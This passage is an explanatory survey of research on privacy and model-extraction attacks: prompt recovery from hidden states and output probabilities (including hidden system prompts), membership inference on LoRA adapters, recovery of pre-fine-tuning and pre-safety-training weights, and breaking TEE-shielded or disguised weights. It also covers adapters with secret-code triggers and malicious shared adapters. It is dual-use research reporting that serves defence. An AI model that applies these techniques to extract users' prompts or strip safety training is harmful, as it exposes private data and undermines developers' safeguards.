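Some users add a private adapter to the shared model, and each volunteer then receives only the adapter weights for their own layers. Keeping the other adapter weights secret did little to protect users' text. The last participant still recovered 85.4% of tokens from an adapted Llama-65B and about 90% from two smaller adapted models.

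### Recovering text without the other layers

An attacker can also recover other people's text without the other participants' weights. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025), the attacker could only observe incoming hidden states and send their own prompts through the system. With unlimited prompts and some sample text, the attacks recovered more than 90% of tokens on models including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. With few prompts and no sample text, they usually recovered more than 50%.

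These attacks work because each hidden state reflects its own token far more than the tokens before it. When Luo and colleagues changed one word in a sentence, the state at that position changed much more than later states. States for the same token therefore cluster together, and the attacker can learn to recognise the clusters. Early layers leaked more than late ones.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, measured the effect of depth on a 32-layer Llama 2 model whose weights the attacker had. They used 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. The rates below are for whichever of their two attacks worked better at each layer:

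| Layer the states came from | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 27.4% |
| 32 (last) | 4.0% |

Depth thus makes exact recovery harder, but the middle layers still gave away about three prompts in ten.

Dong and colleagues also tried much longer prompts. From the middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, they recovered a 4,112-token medical question with an F1 score of 86.9. Many of the errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". Coding prompts were somewhat harder to recover from Llama 3, but not from Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model. From its middle layer, they recovered 64% of one set of long coding prompts exactly.

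A separate model, trained without access to the weights to translate hidden states into text, recovered 61.4% of prompts exactly when they averaged 26 tokens, 13% at 89 tokens and none at 177. The shortest prompts came from the collection it had trained on, so unfamiliar text probably accounts for part of the drop. It did much better on medical text than on code, and it produced nothing meaningful for code in the tests on long prompts.

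Like volunteers, outside safety auditors might see hidden states. A company might give them access because researchers have found that these states can reveal when a model is making something up or when someone is trying to jailbreak it. Dong and colleagues point out that an auditor could then reconstruct users' prompts, which may include medical or business secrets.

Other intermediate results leak too. A model saves part of its attention calculation for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which a provider could recover the prompt from a single layer of this stored data. In models that accept images, the hidden states they pass on carry both the image and the text, and *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) develops a method for reconstructing both.

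### What protection costs in shared inference

Adding noise protects text less well here than it does for stored embeddings, because the remaining layers need accurate hidden states to produce sensible text. When Qu and colleagues had each participant add noise to the states before passing them on, the attack still recovered 79.5% of tokens at a noise level that severely damaged the model's writing. Rounding the states to 8 bits barely hindered the attack, and rounding them to 4 bits weakened the attack but also damaged the text.

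Dong and colleagues got similar results with four defences, including noise with a formal privacy guarantee and randomly deleting part of each hidden state. When they added noise to the model's input vectors, its MMLU score fell below 40%, while the attack was almost unaffected. Adding enough noise to stop the attack reduced the score to the level of guessing, about 25%.

*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a set of tests for models split between a user and a server, includes a defence that blends each hidden state with a private decoy from earlier text. Without the defence, one attack recovered 94.2% of tokens and 13.7% of documents exactly. With it, attacks recovered at most 1.5% of documents exactly, but they still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens and 48% to 66% of people's names. A company that judged the defence by exact document recovery would badly overestimate the privacy it provides.

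The leak is larger when the user and server train together, because the server's side of the exchange includes gradients, which show how each number should change to reduce the model's error. Using them raised token recovery to 97.4% and exact document recovery to 37.8%.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it would solve the problem in principle. Qu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues consider it currently far too slow for large models. Dong and colleagues instead recommend running the model inside protected hardware that hides the data even from the machine's operator. Qu and colleagues advise users to share layers only with people they trust and to keep sensitive information out of their prompts. They notified the developers of Petals and LocalAI, another project that offers shared inference, 60 days before publishing.

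The server that runs the later layers can try to expose a user's text while following the protocol exactly, and the user has no way to detect it. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes such an attacker, which works only from what it legitimately receives, and calls a simple attack of this kind "remarkably effective".

### Recovering a hidden prompt from output probabilities

A company that builds a chatbot usually puts its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's messages. Customers don't see this text, but it affects the probability of every token in the answer. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used those probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts.

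The logprobs contain the whole final hidden state, up to a linear change, because the output matrix computes every logit from it. In the four-token model from earlier, the hidden state (1, 2) gives the logits (1, 2, 3, 0). Each logprob differs from its logit by the same unknown amount, which cancels when an outsider subtracts one logprob from another. Subtracting B's logprob from C's gives 3 − 2 = 1, and subtracting A's from C's gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the outsider recovers both numbers in the hidden state. With another output matrix, the differences would usually be mixtures of the two numbers, but they would contain the same information.

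Three logprobs were enough to recover two numbers, and in general an attacker needs about one more logprob than the model's width. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Nazir and colleagues put this at about 4,600 logprobs per step, compared with 100,277 for the whole vocabulary. This made it practical to use many steps of an answer instead of just the first. Later steps help because a model often repeats or paraphrases parts of its prompt as it answers.

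The attacker must be able to collect logprobs for the same set of tokens at each step, and must train a reconstruction model on the target's answers to known prompts. The researchers trained on 2 million instructions. Prompts in this collection are short, averaging 26 tokens in the sample Dong and colleagues measured. The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly from 32 steps of each answer. The earlier methods differ from row to row, and the table shows the best result among them for each row.

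| Prompts | Llama 2 Chat, earlier methods | Llama 2 Chat, new method | Llama 3 Instruct, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 23.4% | 45.4% | 32.6% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversations with an assistant | 6.6% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

Training and testing on longer answers raised the Llama 2 Chat results to 51.1%, 60.5% and 13.0%. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 is harder to attack because its developers trained it more thoroughly to be safe and follow instructions.

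Real system prompts were much harder to recover. On two public collections, the reconstructions had F1 scores of 38 and 34, rising to 51 and 44 after the researchers adapted their model to 50 examples from each. The method also transferred poorly between models. A version trained on Llama 2 scored 38 on Mistral 7B, while an older method that uses only the text of the answers scored 61. An attacker would therefore do best with a copy of the target model, or enough access to collect a large training set from it.

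Removing logit bias, the simplest defence against theft of the output matrix, also blocks this attack, though customers again lose the feature. It doesn't stop attacks that use only text, one of which exactly recovered 21% of the Llama 2 Chat prompts in the first row.

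## What do adapters give away?

An attacker can use an adapter to learn whether a particular text was in its training data, roughly how many pictures it was trained on, and what the training taught the model. With several fine-tuned versions of one model, an attacker can also recover the weights they all started from, even if the developer never published those weights. Most of these attacks work better, or only work, when the attacker also has the model that the adapter modifies, which is usually public.

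### Why people share them so freely

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in a language model has about 16.8 million entries. A LoRA adapter for it might consist of two matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have 131,072 entries, about 0.8% as many.

The 16 is the adapter's rank. Multiplying the thin matrices gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 table of changes, but the table responds to only 16 directions in the incoming hidden state. The adapter has no effect on a state with no component in any of them. This is often enough, because fine-tuning seems to change a matrix in fairly simple ways. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) traces the method to that hypothesis, and cites evidence that adapters keep a model closer to its original knowledge than full fine-tuning does, but fit the new data less closely.

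The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 128 matrices of this size in its attention layers. Rank-16 adapters for all 128 have 16.8 million weights in total, as many as one of the matrices. The adapters take up about 34 megabytes, compared with more than 13 gigabytes for the model.

Adapters also take less graphics memory to train than a full model. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of 60 gigabytes for fine-tuning all of a 7-billion-weight Llama model and 16 gigabytes for training an adapter, or 6 if the model's own weights are rounded to 4 bits. By the end of 2023, Hugging Face had more than 12,000 LoRA models, some with over 100,000 downloads a month. Civitai, a marketplace for image generators, has many more.

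An adapter works only with its base model. Ran and colleagues argue that a public base model helps an attacker learn about the adapter's training data, and that some earlier studies overlooked how much it helps when they concluded that adapters are too small to reveal that data.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It matters when membership is itself private, such as when the training data is one clinic's patient records. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text, since models usually predict their training text better than other text.

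Some text is easy to predict even if a model never trained on it, so an attacker can better identify an adapter's training data by comparing the adapted model's errors with the base model's. Suppose the error on a stock phrase falls from 1.2 in the base model to 1.1 in the adapted model, while the error on a clinical note falls from 3.0 to 2.0. The phrase still has the lower error, but the note is more likely to be training data because the adapter reduced its error much more. Anyone who downloads an adapter can make this comparison, because the adapter's description normally names its base model.

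Ran and colleagues tested fifteen attacks on adapters for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They trained each adapter on 8,000 to 10,000 items, then tried to tell 512 of those items apart from 512 similar ones they had held back. The scores below are for Llama 2 and, as in the tokenizer studies, are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Simplest test | Best attack without the base model | The same attack with the base model |
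|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Conversations with a chatbot | 0.530 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.775 |

Even at the highest score, the attack would rank a text from outside the training data above one from inside it nearly one time in four. An attacker could draw fairly reliable conclusions about a large batch of records, but not about one person's record.

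The amount of training matters more than the choice of attack. These adapters had made three passes over their data, which is about when they did best on new text. After ten passes, the best attack scores were close to 1, especially for Llama 2, but the adapters had also become worse at their tasks, so a careful owner would have stopped training earlier.

An adapter's size also affects how much it gives away. *JUMP* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in missing words across a passage instead of writing from left to right. With the base model for comparison, the attack's score rose from 0.512 for the smallest adapters to 0.675 for the largest. Without it, the score rose only from 0.498 to 0.544, so an owner who tested an adapter without using the base would have seen little cause for concern. The larger adapters were also more accurate, so an owner who chose the smallest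 would lose accuracy.

Owners can reduce this risk with little loss of usefulness. Dropout, which switches off a random share of connections at each training step, lowered the best attack's score by up to 0.154 at a rate of 95%, and the adapters stayed about as useful. Adapting fewer parts of the model also helps. When Ran and colleagues adapted just one of the matrices in each of Llama 2's feed-forward blocks, the score on news articles fell from 0.765 to 0.585, while the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, rose only from 1.098 to 1.110. Shrinking the weights during training did not help enough. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example affects the result much, did not help enough either, because it made the adapters less useful.

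Other setups have the same weakness. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that combining several adapters by ordinary arithmetic leaves the result open to membership inference, and proposes a different way of merging them to protect against it. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) extends the attacks to models that take images as input, again assuming the attacker has the public base model.

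### How many pictures?

Membership inference can only check texts or pictures that the attacker already has, and it can't show when the attacker has found all the training data. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, therefore tried to estimate the number of training pictures from the adapter's weights.

Researchers noticed that adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion had larger weights when they had trained on fewer pictures. The cause is probably overfitting, since a model trained repeatedly on the same three pictures starts to memorise them, which pushes its weights further from their starting point. The researchers trained adapters on picture sets of known size and matched each new adapter to the ones with the most similar weights. They compared two measures of similarity. One used only the overall size of the changes in each layer,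 and the other used the adapter's singular values, which give the strength of the change in each of its directions.

| Possible set sizes | Correct, overall size only | Correct, singular values | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 65% | 69% | 17% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 85% | 86% | 17% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 87% | 92% | 20% |

These percentages make the method look more precise than it is, because it only had to pick from five or six listed sizes. In the second and third rows those sizes are far apart, and a real training set might have a size that isn't listed, such as 37 pictures. Most of the wrong answers were close, though. In the first row, the answer was off by 0.36 pictures on average. The method was less accurate on Stable Diffusion 2, where it got 77% correct for sets of up to 50 pictures.

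The number of training pictures is not very sensitive by itself. Salama and colleagues suggest a benign use for it: a stock-photo agency could bill customers for the number of pictures they trained on. But an attacker rebuilding a training set piece by piece could use it to tell roughly when to stop.

### Rebuilding pictures from shared updates

Federated training lets several organisations, such as hospitals, improve a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own machines and sends the server only the resulting weight changes. If the participants use LoRA, they send only changes to the adapter.

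An update depends on the training data, so the server can search for pictures that would have produced the same update. A low rank makes this harder because the update contains fewer numbers, and many wrong pictures fit it. The server often recovers the right patches of a picture but puts them in the wrong places. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found that the server can remove much of this ambiguity by designing the model so that every layer also learns where each patch belongs, provided participants report those changes too.

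The attack was tested on a small vision model and compared with an earlier one. To keep the results realistic, both attacks used an image generator trained on similar pictures. The table gives the results' structural similarity to the original picture, where 1 means identical, for updates computed from a single picture.

| Pictures | Earlier attack | With position data |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects and animals (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.34 | 0.79 |
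| Cars (64 × 64) | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Celebrities' faces (128 × 128) | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Individual people and cars were recognisable in the rebuilt pictures. The attack still outperformed the earlier one when the adapter's rank was cut from 128 to 16, so a small adapter does not guarantee privacy.

Training on one picture at a time is unusual, though, and it favours the attacker. With four pictures in an update, similarity on the small photographs fell to 0.63. When participants took several training steps on 16 pictures before reporting an update, which is closer to normal practice, similarity was about 0.22. The improvement over the earlier attack was still statistically significant, but reconstructions that poor would reveal much less.

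Badiya and colleagues call their server "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the agreed process and only studies what it receives. That description is generous, because the server chose a model design that leaks more. They point out that the design's extra parts also improve the model's accuracy, so participants might accept them without suspicion. Earlier attacks on adapter updates needed the server to tamper with the model's weights, which participants could more easily detect.

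Adding noise to the updates worked as a defence. A small amount reduced similarity from 0.79 to 0.31, and ten times as much reduced it to 0.03, but noise also lowers the accuracy of the shared model. Capping the size of each update barely helped on its own, leaving similarity at 0.77.

### What did the fine-tune teach?

Each training example shifts a model's weights slightly, and the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning is the sum of these shifts. A model is therefore likely to learn similar things from texts that would shift its weights in the same direction.

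In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this idea to choose public text as a substitute for secret training data. They had the weights from before and after fine-tuning but none of the real data. They picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the fine-tuned model, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The table gives that copy's accuracy on three classification tasks.

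| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | The real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages worked much better than random ones but were not much more like the real data. On the news task, they shared 85% of their vocabulary with it, compared with 82% for the random passages. A competitor could use the method to copy some of a fine-tune's gains, but would learn little about whose documents went into it. The method would be more worrying if the public collection already contained the real data, because it did better as the share of real data in the collection rose.

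In a second test, on ordinary text, the method reduced the perplexity of a 3-billion-weight Llama model to 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random passages and 2.01 for the real data. For the 1-billion-weight version, comparing the weights added almost nothing. The method reached 2.61, and choosing the passages that the fine-tuned model predicted best reached 2.63.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the subject of a fine-tune directly. They ran models on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning and compared the hidden states for the first few words. The average difference pointed to the subject of the training. When they amplified this difference in a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the model answered a request for a joke with text about cake recipes.

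An AI agent given these clues tried to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

This works well because the training was narrow. If every example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by leaning towards cakes all the time, even in a sentence about something else. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade fell below the level for naming the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An adapter trained on one company's product manuals would therefore probably reveal its subject, while a general assistant's adapter probably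 would not.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how they had been modified. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained a further adapter on 4,660 of these so that a modified model would name its hidden topic when asked. In tests of the remaining 100 on one Qwen model, the modified model's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the further adapter and 1.21 without it.

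The method never found the secret codes in 100 attempts on each of five models. It also did not carry over to a different kind of change. The adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when used to summarise news stories that other adapters had taught. The results are a good demonstration that the weights contain the information, but nobody could yet rely on the method to explain an unfamiliar adapter.

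An attacker can learn about an adapter from its weights alone, without running the model. The adapter's two thin matrices have the same ambiguity as a stolen output matrix, since many different pairs have the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each adapter to a standard form that removes this ambiguity, then trains a network to predict from that form what the adapter does and how well it performs. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) finds that adapters' weights differ mainly by training objective.

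Auditors want the same information as attackers. A marketplace could check whether an adapter does what its description promises, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) looks for subjects that an image adapter can draw but its seller did not mention. Such checks also help against malicious adapters, which an attacker builds with a hidden behaviour and shares for others to install. In the leaks described here, by contrast, the owner is honest and the attacker only studies what the owner has shared.

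### Recovering the weights from before fine-tuning

After training an adapter, a developer can add it to the base model's weights and publish only the sum. An attacker can't tell from one sum which part came from the base, but several sums can be enough if they all share the same base.

A list of three numbers shows why. Suppose someone changes one number in a secret list, and publishes the result. They do this three times, starting from the same list each time:

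(5, 9, 8), (2, 3, 8), (5, 3, 1)

Only (5, 3, 8) and (2, 9, 8) differ from each of the first two lists in just one place, so the original must be one of them. The third list differs from (2, 9, 8) in all three places, so the original must be (5, 3, 8), though nobody published it.

A low-rank change can alter every entry in a matrix, so it is not visible at a glance, but it restricts the possibilities much as changing only one number would. The base matrix must differ from every published version by a low-rank change, and with enough versions only one matrix fits.

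Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that this works on full-size models. They used public base models, so they could check the recovered weights against the true ones. The table gives the typical difference per weight from the true base, for one fine-tuned version and for the recovered base.

| Base model | Versions used | One fine-tuned version | Recovered base |
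|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, versions trained to follow instructions | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, versions also trained to prefer better-rated answers | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

Simply averaging the versions only about halved the difference. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of visible difference where 0 means identical, pictures from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 against the original's, while pictures from the fine-tuned versions, which were adapters that hobbyists had posted on Civitai, scored 0.514. The recovery needs no training data and does not involve running the model. For Mistral-7B, it took under five minutes on a cluster of consumer graphics cards.

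The method fails when there are too few versions or when the changes are not simple enough. In the list example, if each published list could differ from the original in two places, any of the three could be the original. With five versions of the image classifier, the typical error was about 10⁻⁸ for rank-8 adapters but 4 × 10⁻³ for rank 32, no better than using a fine-tuned version unchanged. The preference-trained Mistral needed eight versions before its text matched the original's, although its numerical error was already small with fewer. Horwitz and colleagues did not try the method on models whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights. They expect that case to be the hardest, since the changes then need not have a low rank.

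### If only safety-trained versions are public

Developers often keep the raw model to themselves and publish a version trained to refuse harmful requests. Horwitz and colleagues warned that this protection fails if the developer uses LoRA for the safety training and publishes several versions. At the time, they knew of no model released that way, but both practices were becoming more common.

The method recovers whatever the published versions have in common. If a developer safety-trains a model once and then makes a coding version and a medical version from it, an attacker who combines them gets the safety-trained model, with its refusals intact. The attacker can recover the raw model only if each version has its own low-rank safety training on top of it. A developer can therefore avoid most of the risk by safety-training the model once, before making the versions, or by training all the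 weights. Publishing fewer versions also helps.

The harm from recovering the original weights depends on what the safety training was hiding. Anyone with an open model's weights can already retrain it, and *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters* cites a finding that as few as ten harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so an attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing does not need the original weights. Recovery would matter more if the developer had used the adapter to remove a dangerous ability or private information that an attacker could not easily restore by retraining.

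In 2024 there was no known defence. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes one that encrypts the weights with a low-rank key based on the foundation model's own structure. In tests against the method of Horwitz and colleagues, the recovered weights were far from the originals even when the attacker had many adapters. Random keys and keys made from the adapter alone did not protect the weights. The encryption added 0.2% to the model's weights and 0.4% to its computation. It can only protect future releases, because a developer who has already published several unencrypted versions cannot take them back.

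## Can hidden layers be rebuilt from the public ones?

Attackers can usually rebuild hidden layers well enough to copy what a model does if those layers are lightly retrained versions of public ones. They start with the public layers and correct them using a few of the model's answers. Hiding layers has worked better when developers kept every privately trained weight secret or withheld early layers of a language model.

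These studies measure how much an exposed part helps by comparing an attacker who has it with one who sees only the product's answers and trains a copy on them. In most of the studies, the second attacker can also download the public model the product was built from, so the gap between the two attackers shows how much the developer's own exposed weights help.

### A private layer on a public encoder

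To sort reviews into positive and negative, a developer can take a public text encoder, add one layer that turns its vectors into category scores, and train only that layer. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin et al., 2021) showed that an outsider can calculate that private layer from the probabilities the service returns.

An attacker who steals an output matrix through an API gets only a transformed version of it, because they can't see the hidden states. Here the attacker can run the public encoder and see the exact input to the private layer. Suppose the encoder's vectors have two numbers, and the private layer doubles the first, subtracts the second and adds 1. Three reviews with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would score 3, 0 and 2. An attacker who knows the vectors and scores has three equations for three unknown constants, and the only solution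 is 2, −1 and 1. The service returns probabilities instead of scores, but the difference between two categories' logprobs gives the same information.

BERT-base, a public encoder from Google, produces vectors of 768 numbers, so the sentiment task has 769 unknowns. Copying models built on BERT-base and a smaller version of it took between 513 and 1,536 queries, and every copy gave the same answer as the original on every test input. The table shows the results for BERT-base, including models whose developer had also retrained the encoder.

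| Task | Encoder left as published: model's accuracy | Copy agrees with model | Encoder retrained: model's accuracy | Copy agrees with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 75% | 100% | 91% | 83% |
| How do two sentences relate? (3 answers) | 43% | 100% | 83% | 44% |

The models that were copied perfectly had an accuracy of 43%, not far above the 33% that guessing would achieve, so most developers would retrain the encoder. The public encoder then gives only approximately the right vectors, which makes the calculated layer less accurate.

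Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so software that looks for strange queries would not notice the attack. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected rounding the probabilities or adding noise to them to help defend against it, but did not test either.

### Adding a recovered layer to distillation

The answers-only attacker did better on the models with retrained encoders. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) describes the standard method, fine-tuning the public encoder on the product's answers. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used it on the sentiment task, 1,536 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original 92% of the time. On the harder task, the same number of queries produced 38% agreement, and 39,270 queries produced 75%.

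They then combined the two methods by distilling a copy and using its encoder, which was closer to the target's than the public one, to calculate the last layer directly. This needed no extra queries. When the number of queries was a tenth of the size of the original training set, the combination was more accurate than distillation alone in 17 of 18 tests, but by at most 3 percentage points. With fewer queries, it was usually worse.

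An attacker could try something similar with a commercial language model by recovering its output matrix through the API and building a student model on top of it. The gain would probably be small there too. The matrix would make complete scores cheaper to collect, but the student would still have to learn all the other layers from those scores.

Keeping the public parts fixed can make an attacker's copy less accurate. *Gecko* (2026) describes a system with a public image encoder and a private one-layer head. The system was 95.5% accurate. With 6,400 queries, a copy whose weights could all change reached 85.7%. One that kept the public network fixed reached 83.4%, and one that kept the complete public encoder fixed reached only 55.8%. These copies learned from examples, but if such a head is linear and the service returns precise probabilities, an attacker could calculate the head's weights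 instead, as in the 2021 attack.

### Shielding part of a model on a device

A company can protect a model on a customer's device with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor whose contents the device's owner cannot normally read. Examples are Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone, which many phones use. Putting a whole model inside a TEE would hide it, but TEEs are slow and have little memory. An image network can run about 50 times slower in a TEE than on a graphics chip, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art language model in one.

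Designers therefore proposed shielding only the sensitive part of the model and running the rest unprotected on the graphics chip. They assumed that the visible part would reveal little more to an attacker than the model's answers do. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such schemes on image classifiers that had started from public models. The attacker copied the visible weights, filled the gaps with weights from a public model, and trained the result on the model's answers, using fewer of them than 1% of the number of examples in the original training set.

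The table shows how accurate the copies were. The middle column covers one network that sorts pictures into 100 categories. The last column gives accuracy relative to the answers-only attacker, averaged over three networks and four sets of pictures.

| What the TEE protected | Copy's accuracy, one example | Average, relative to answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
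| Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| Random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| Nonlinear steps, with the other layers disguised | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| All privately trained weights (TEESlice) | 10.9% | 1.23 |
| The whole model | 15.4% | 1.00 |

None of the five schemes came close to hiding the whole model. They also did little to protect the training data. With only the last layer shielded, an attacker could tell 81% of the time whether a picture had been in the example network's training set, compared with 83% for the unprotected network and 50% for guessing.

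Fine-tuning explains both results. It changes nearly every weight slightly, so what the model learned from private data is spread throughout the network, and no small part contains most of it. The hidden weights also stay close to their public counterparts, so they are easy to approximate.

Shielding more layers helps, but nobody could predict how many would be enough. Protecting one network by shielding its later layers meant shielding 39% of the computation for one set of pictures and all of it for another. On average, the four schemes with an adjustable amount of shielding had to move between 82% and 95% of the computation into the TEE to reduce model theft to what an attacker could achieve with only the model's answers, which defeats the schemes' purpose.

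The ratios somewhat overstate the value of the visible weights, because the answers-only attacker had so few answers to learn from. The text experiments show that an attacker with tens of thousands of answers can do much better. For image classifiers, too, the visible weights probably mainly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, rather than enabling a theft that would otherwise be impossible.

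TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own scheme, separates the public and private parts before training instead of after. The developer leaves a public network unchanged, trains small private add-ons alongside it, and puts all the add-ons in the TEE. The visible weights have never been trained on private data, so an attacker can learn nothing about that data from them. On average, the TEE did about 5% of the computation. In the example, the model's own accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, although the average loss was much smaller. On a desktop computer, TEESlice ran that network six to eight times as fast as shielding everything, and about a fifth as fast as running it unprotected.

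This resembles the public encoder whose private last layer outsiders could copy perfectly. TEESlice avoids that weakness by encrypting the vectors that pass between the graphics chip and the TEE and returning only the chosen category, without probabilities. A developer who used TEESlice but also returned precise probabilities would lose part of that protection.

### Disguising the visible weights

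Other designers still fine-tuned the whole model but disguised its weights. The TEE scrambles a weight matrix before sending it to the graphics chip, the chip multiplies by the scrambled matrix, and the TEE corrects the result. The correction has to take less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. This limits designers to simple operations, such as reordering a matrix's columns and multiplying each column by a secret number.

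*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that these operations leave each column's direction unchanged. A column of numbers is like an arrow, with a length and a direction. Suppose a public model has the columns (1, 2) and (3, −1), and fine-tuning turns them into (1.1, 2) and (3, −0.9). The developer triples the first, doubles the second and swaps them, so the device's owner sees (6, −1.8) and (3.3, 6). The first points almost the same way as (3, −1) and the second almost the same way as (1, 2), so the owner can easily match them to the public columns. Real columns have hundreds of numbers, and mismatched pairs hardly ever point in similar directions.

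Wang and colleagues used this to attack five published schemes on BERT, GPT-2 and an image model, again with labelled data equal to less than 1% of the training set. Their copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as the answers-only attacker's, compared with 1.70 times for copies made with full access. The largest test used a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion weights. Their copy was 95% accurate, the same as with full access, while the answers-only attacker's was 67% accurate.

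Earlier designers often tested their schemes by letting the attacker train directly on the scrambled weights. That attacker did worse than one who ignored the weights, which made the schemes look safe.

The same researchers proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which also changes each column's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret arrow. It cut their attack's advantage from 1.67 times to 1.10 times, and ran between 2.4 and 3.6 times as fast as shielding the whole model. They also argued that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard and use as a basis for encryption.

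ArrowCloak lasted about a year. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that its security argument ran in the wrong direction. To prove ArrowCloak secure, Wang and colleagues needed to show that anyone who could undo it could also solve learning with errors. They had shown only that they could write ArrowCloak's equations in a form similar to learning with errors.

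The scheme also had a practical weakness because all the columns share one secret arrow, which leaves a pattern across the matrix that an attacker can estimate and remove. Liu and colleagues did this using only the public model and the disguised weights, without querying the product. Three rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs. For BERT, the attack took about 12 seconds, and the copy was 91.9% accurate on the sentiment task. In the 2025 tests, an attacker with access only to the model's answers had reached 55% on that task.

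ArrowCloak could use many secret arrows instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on the same BERT model and calculated how much arithmetic the TEE would need for its corrections, compared with doing the protected multiplications itself.

| Secret arrows | Copy agrees with original | TEE's share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
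| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is about what guessing would give. By then the TEE would be doing as much arithmetic as if it had offloaded none of it.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that several published disguises for model weights are combinations of four basic operations, and presents one attack that works against all four together. Against five schemes and a combination of all the operations, the attack's copies averaged 90% to 91% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for copies made with full access and 62.5% for copies made from the model's answers alone. Developers change the disguise regularly so that nobody can study one version for long, but the attack compares successive versions of the same weights, so each change gives it more data.

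One of the five schemes was LoRO. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) had reported that attackers did 0.94 times as well against it as with answers alone. Zhou and colleagues' attack did 1.45 times as well. They tested only LoRO's way of disguising weights, not the complete system, but the disguise was the part meant to protect the weights.

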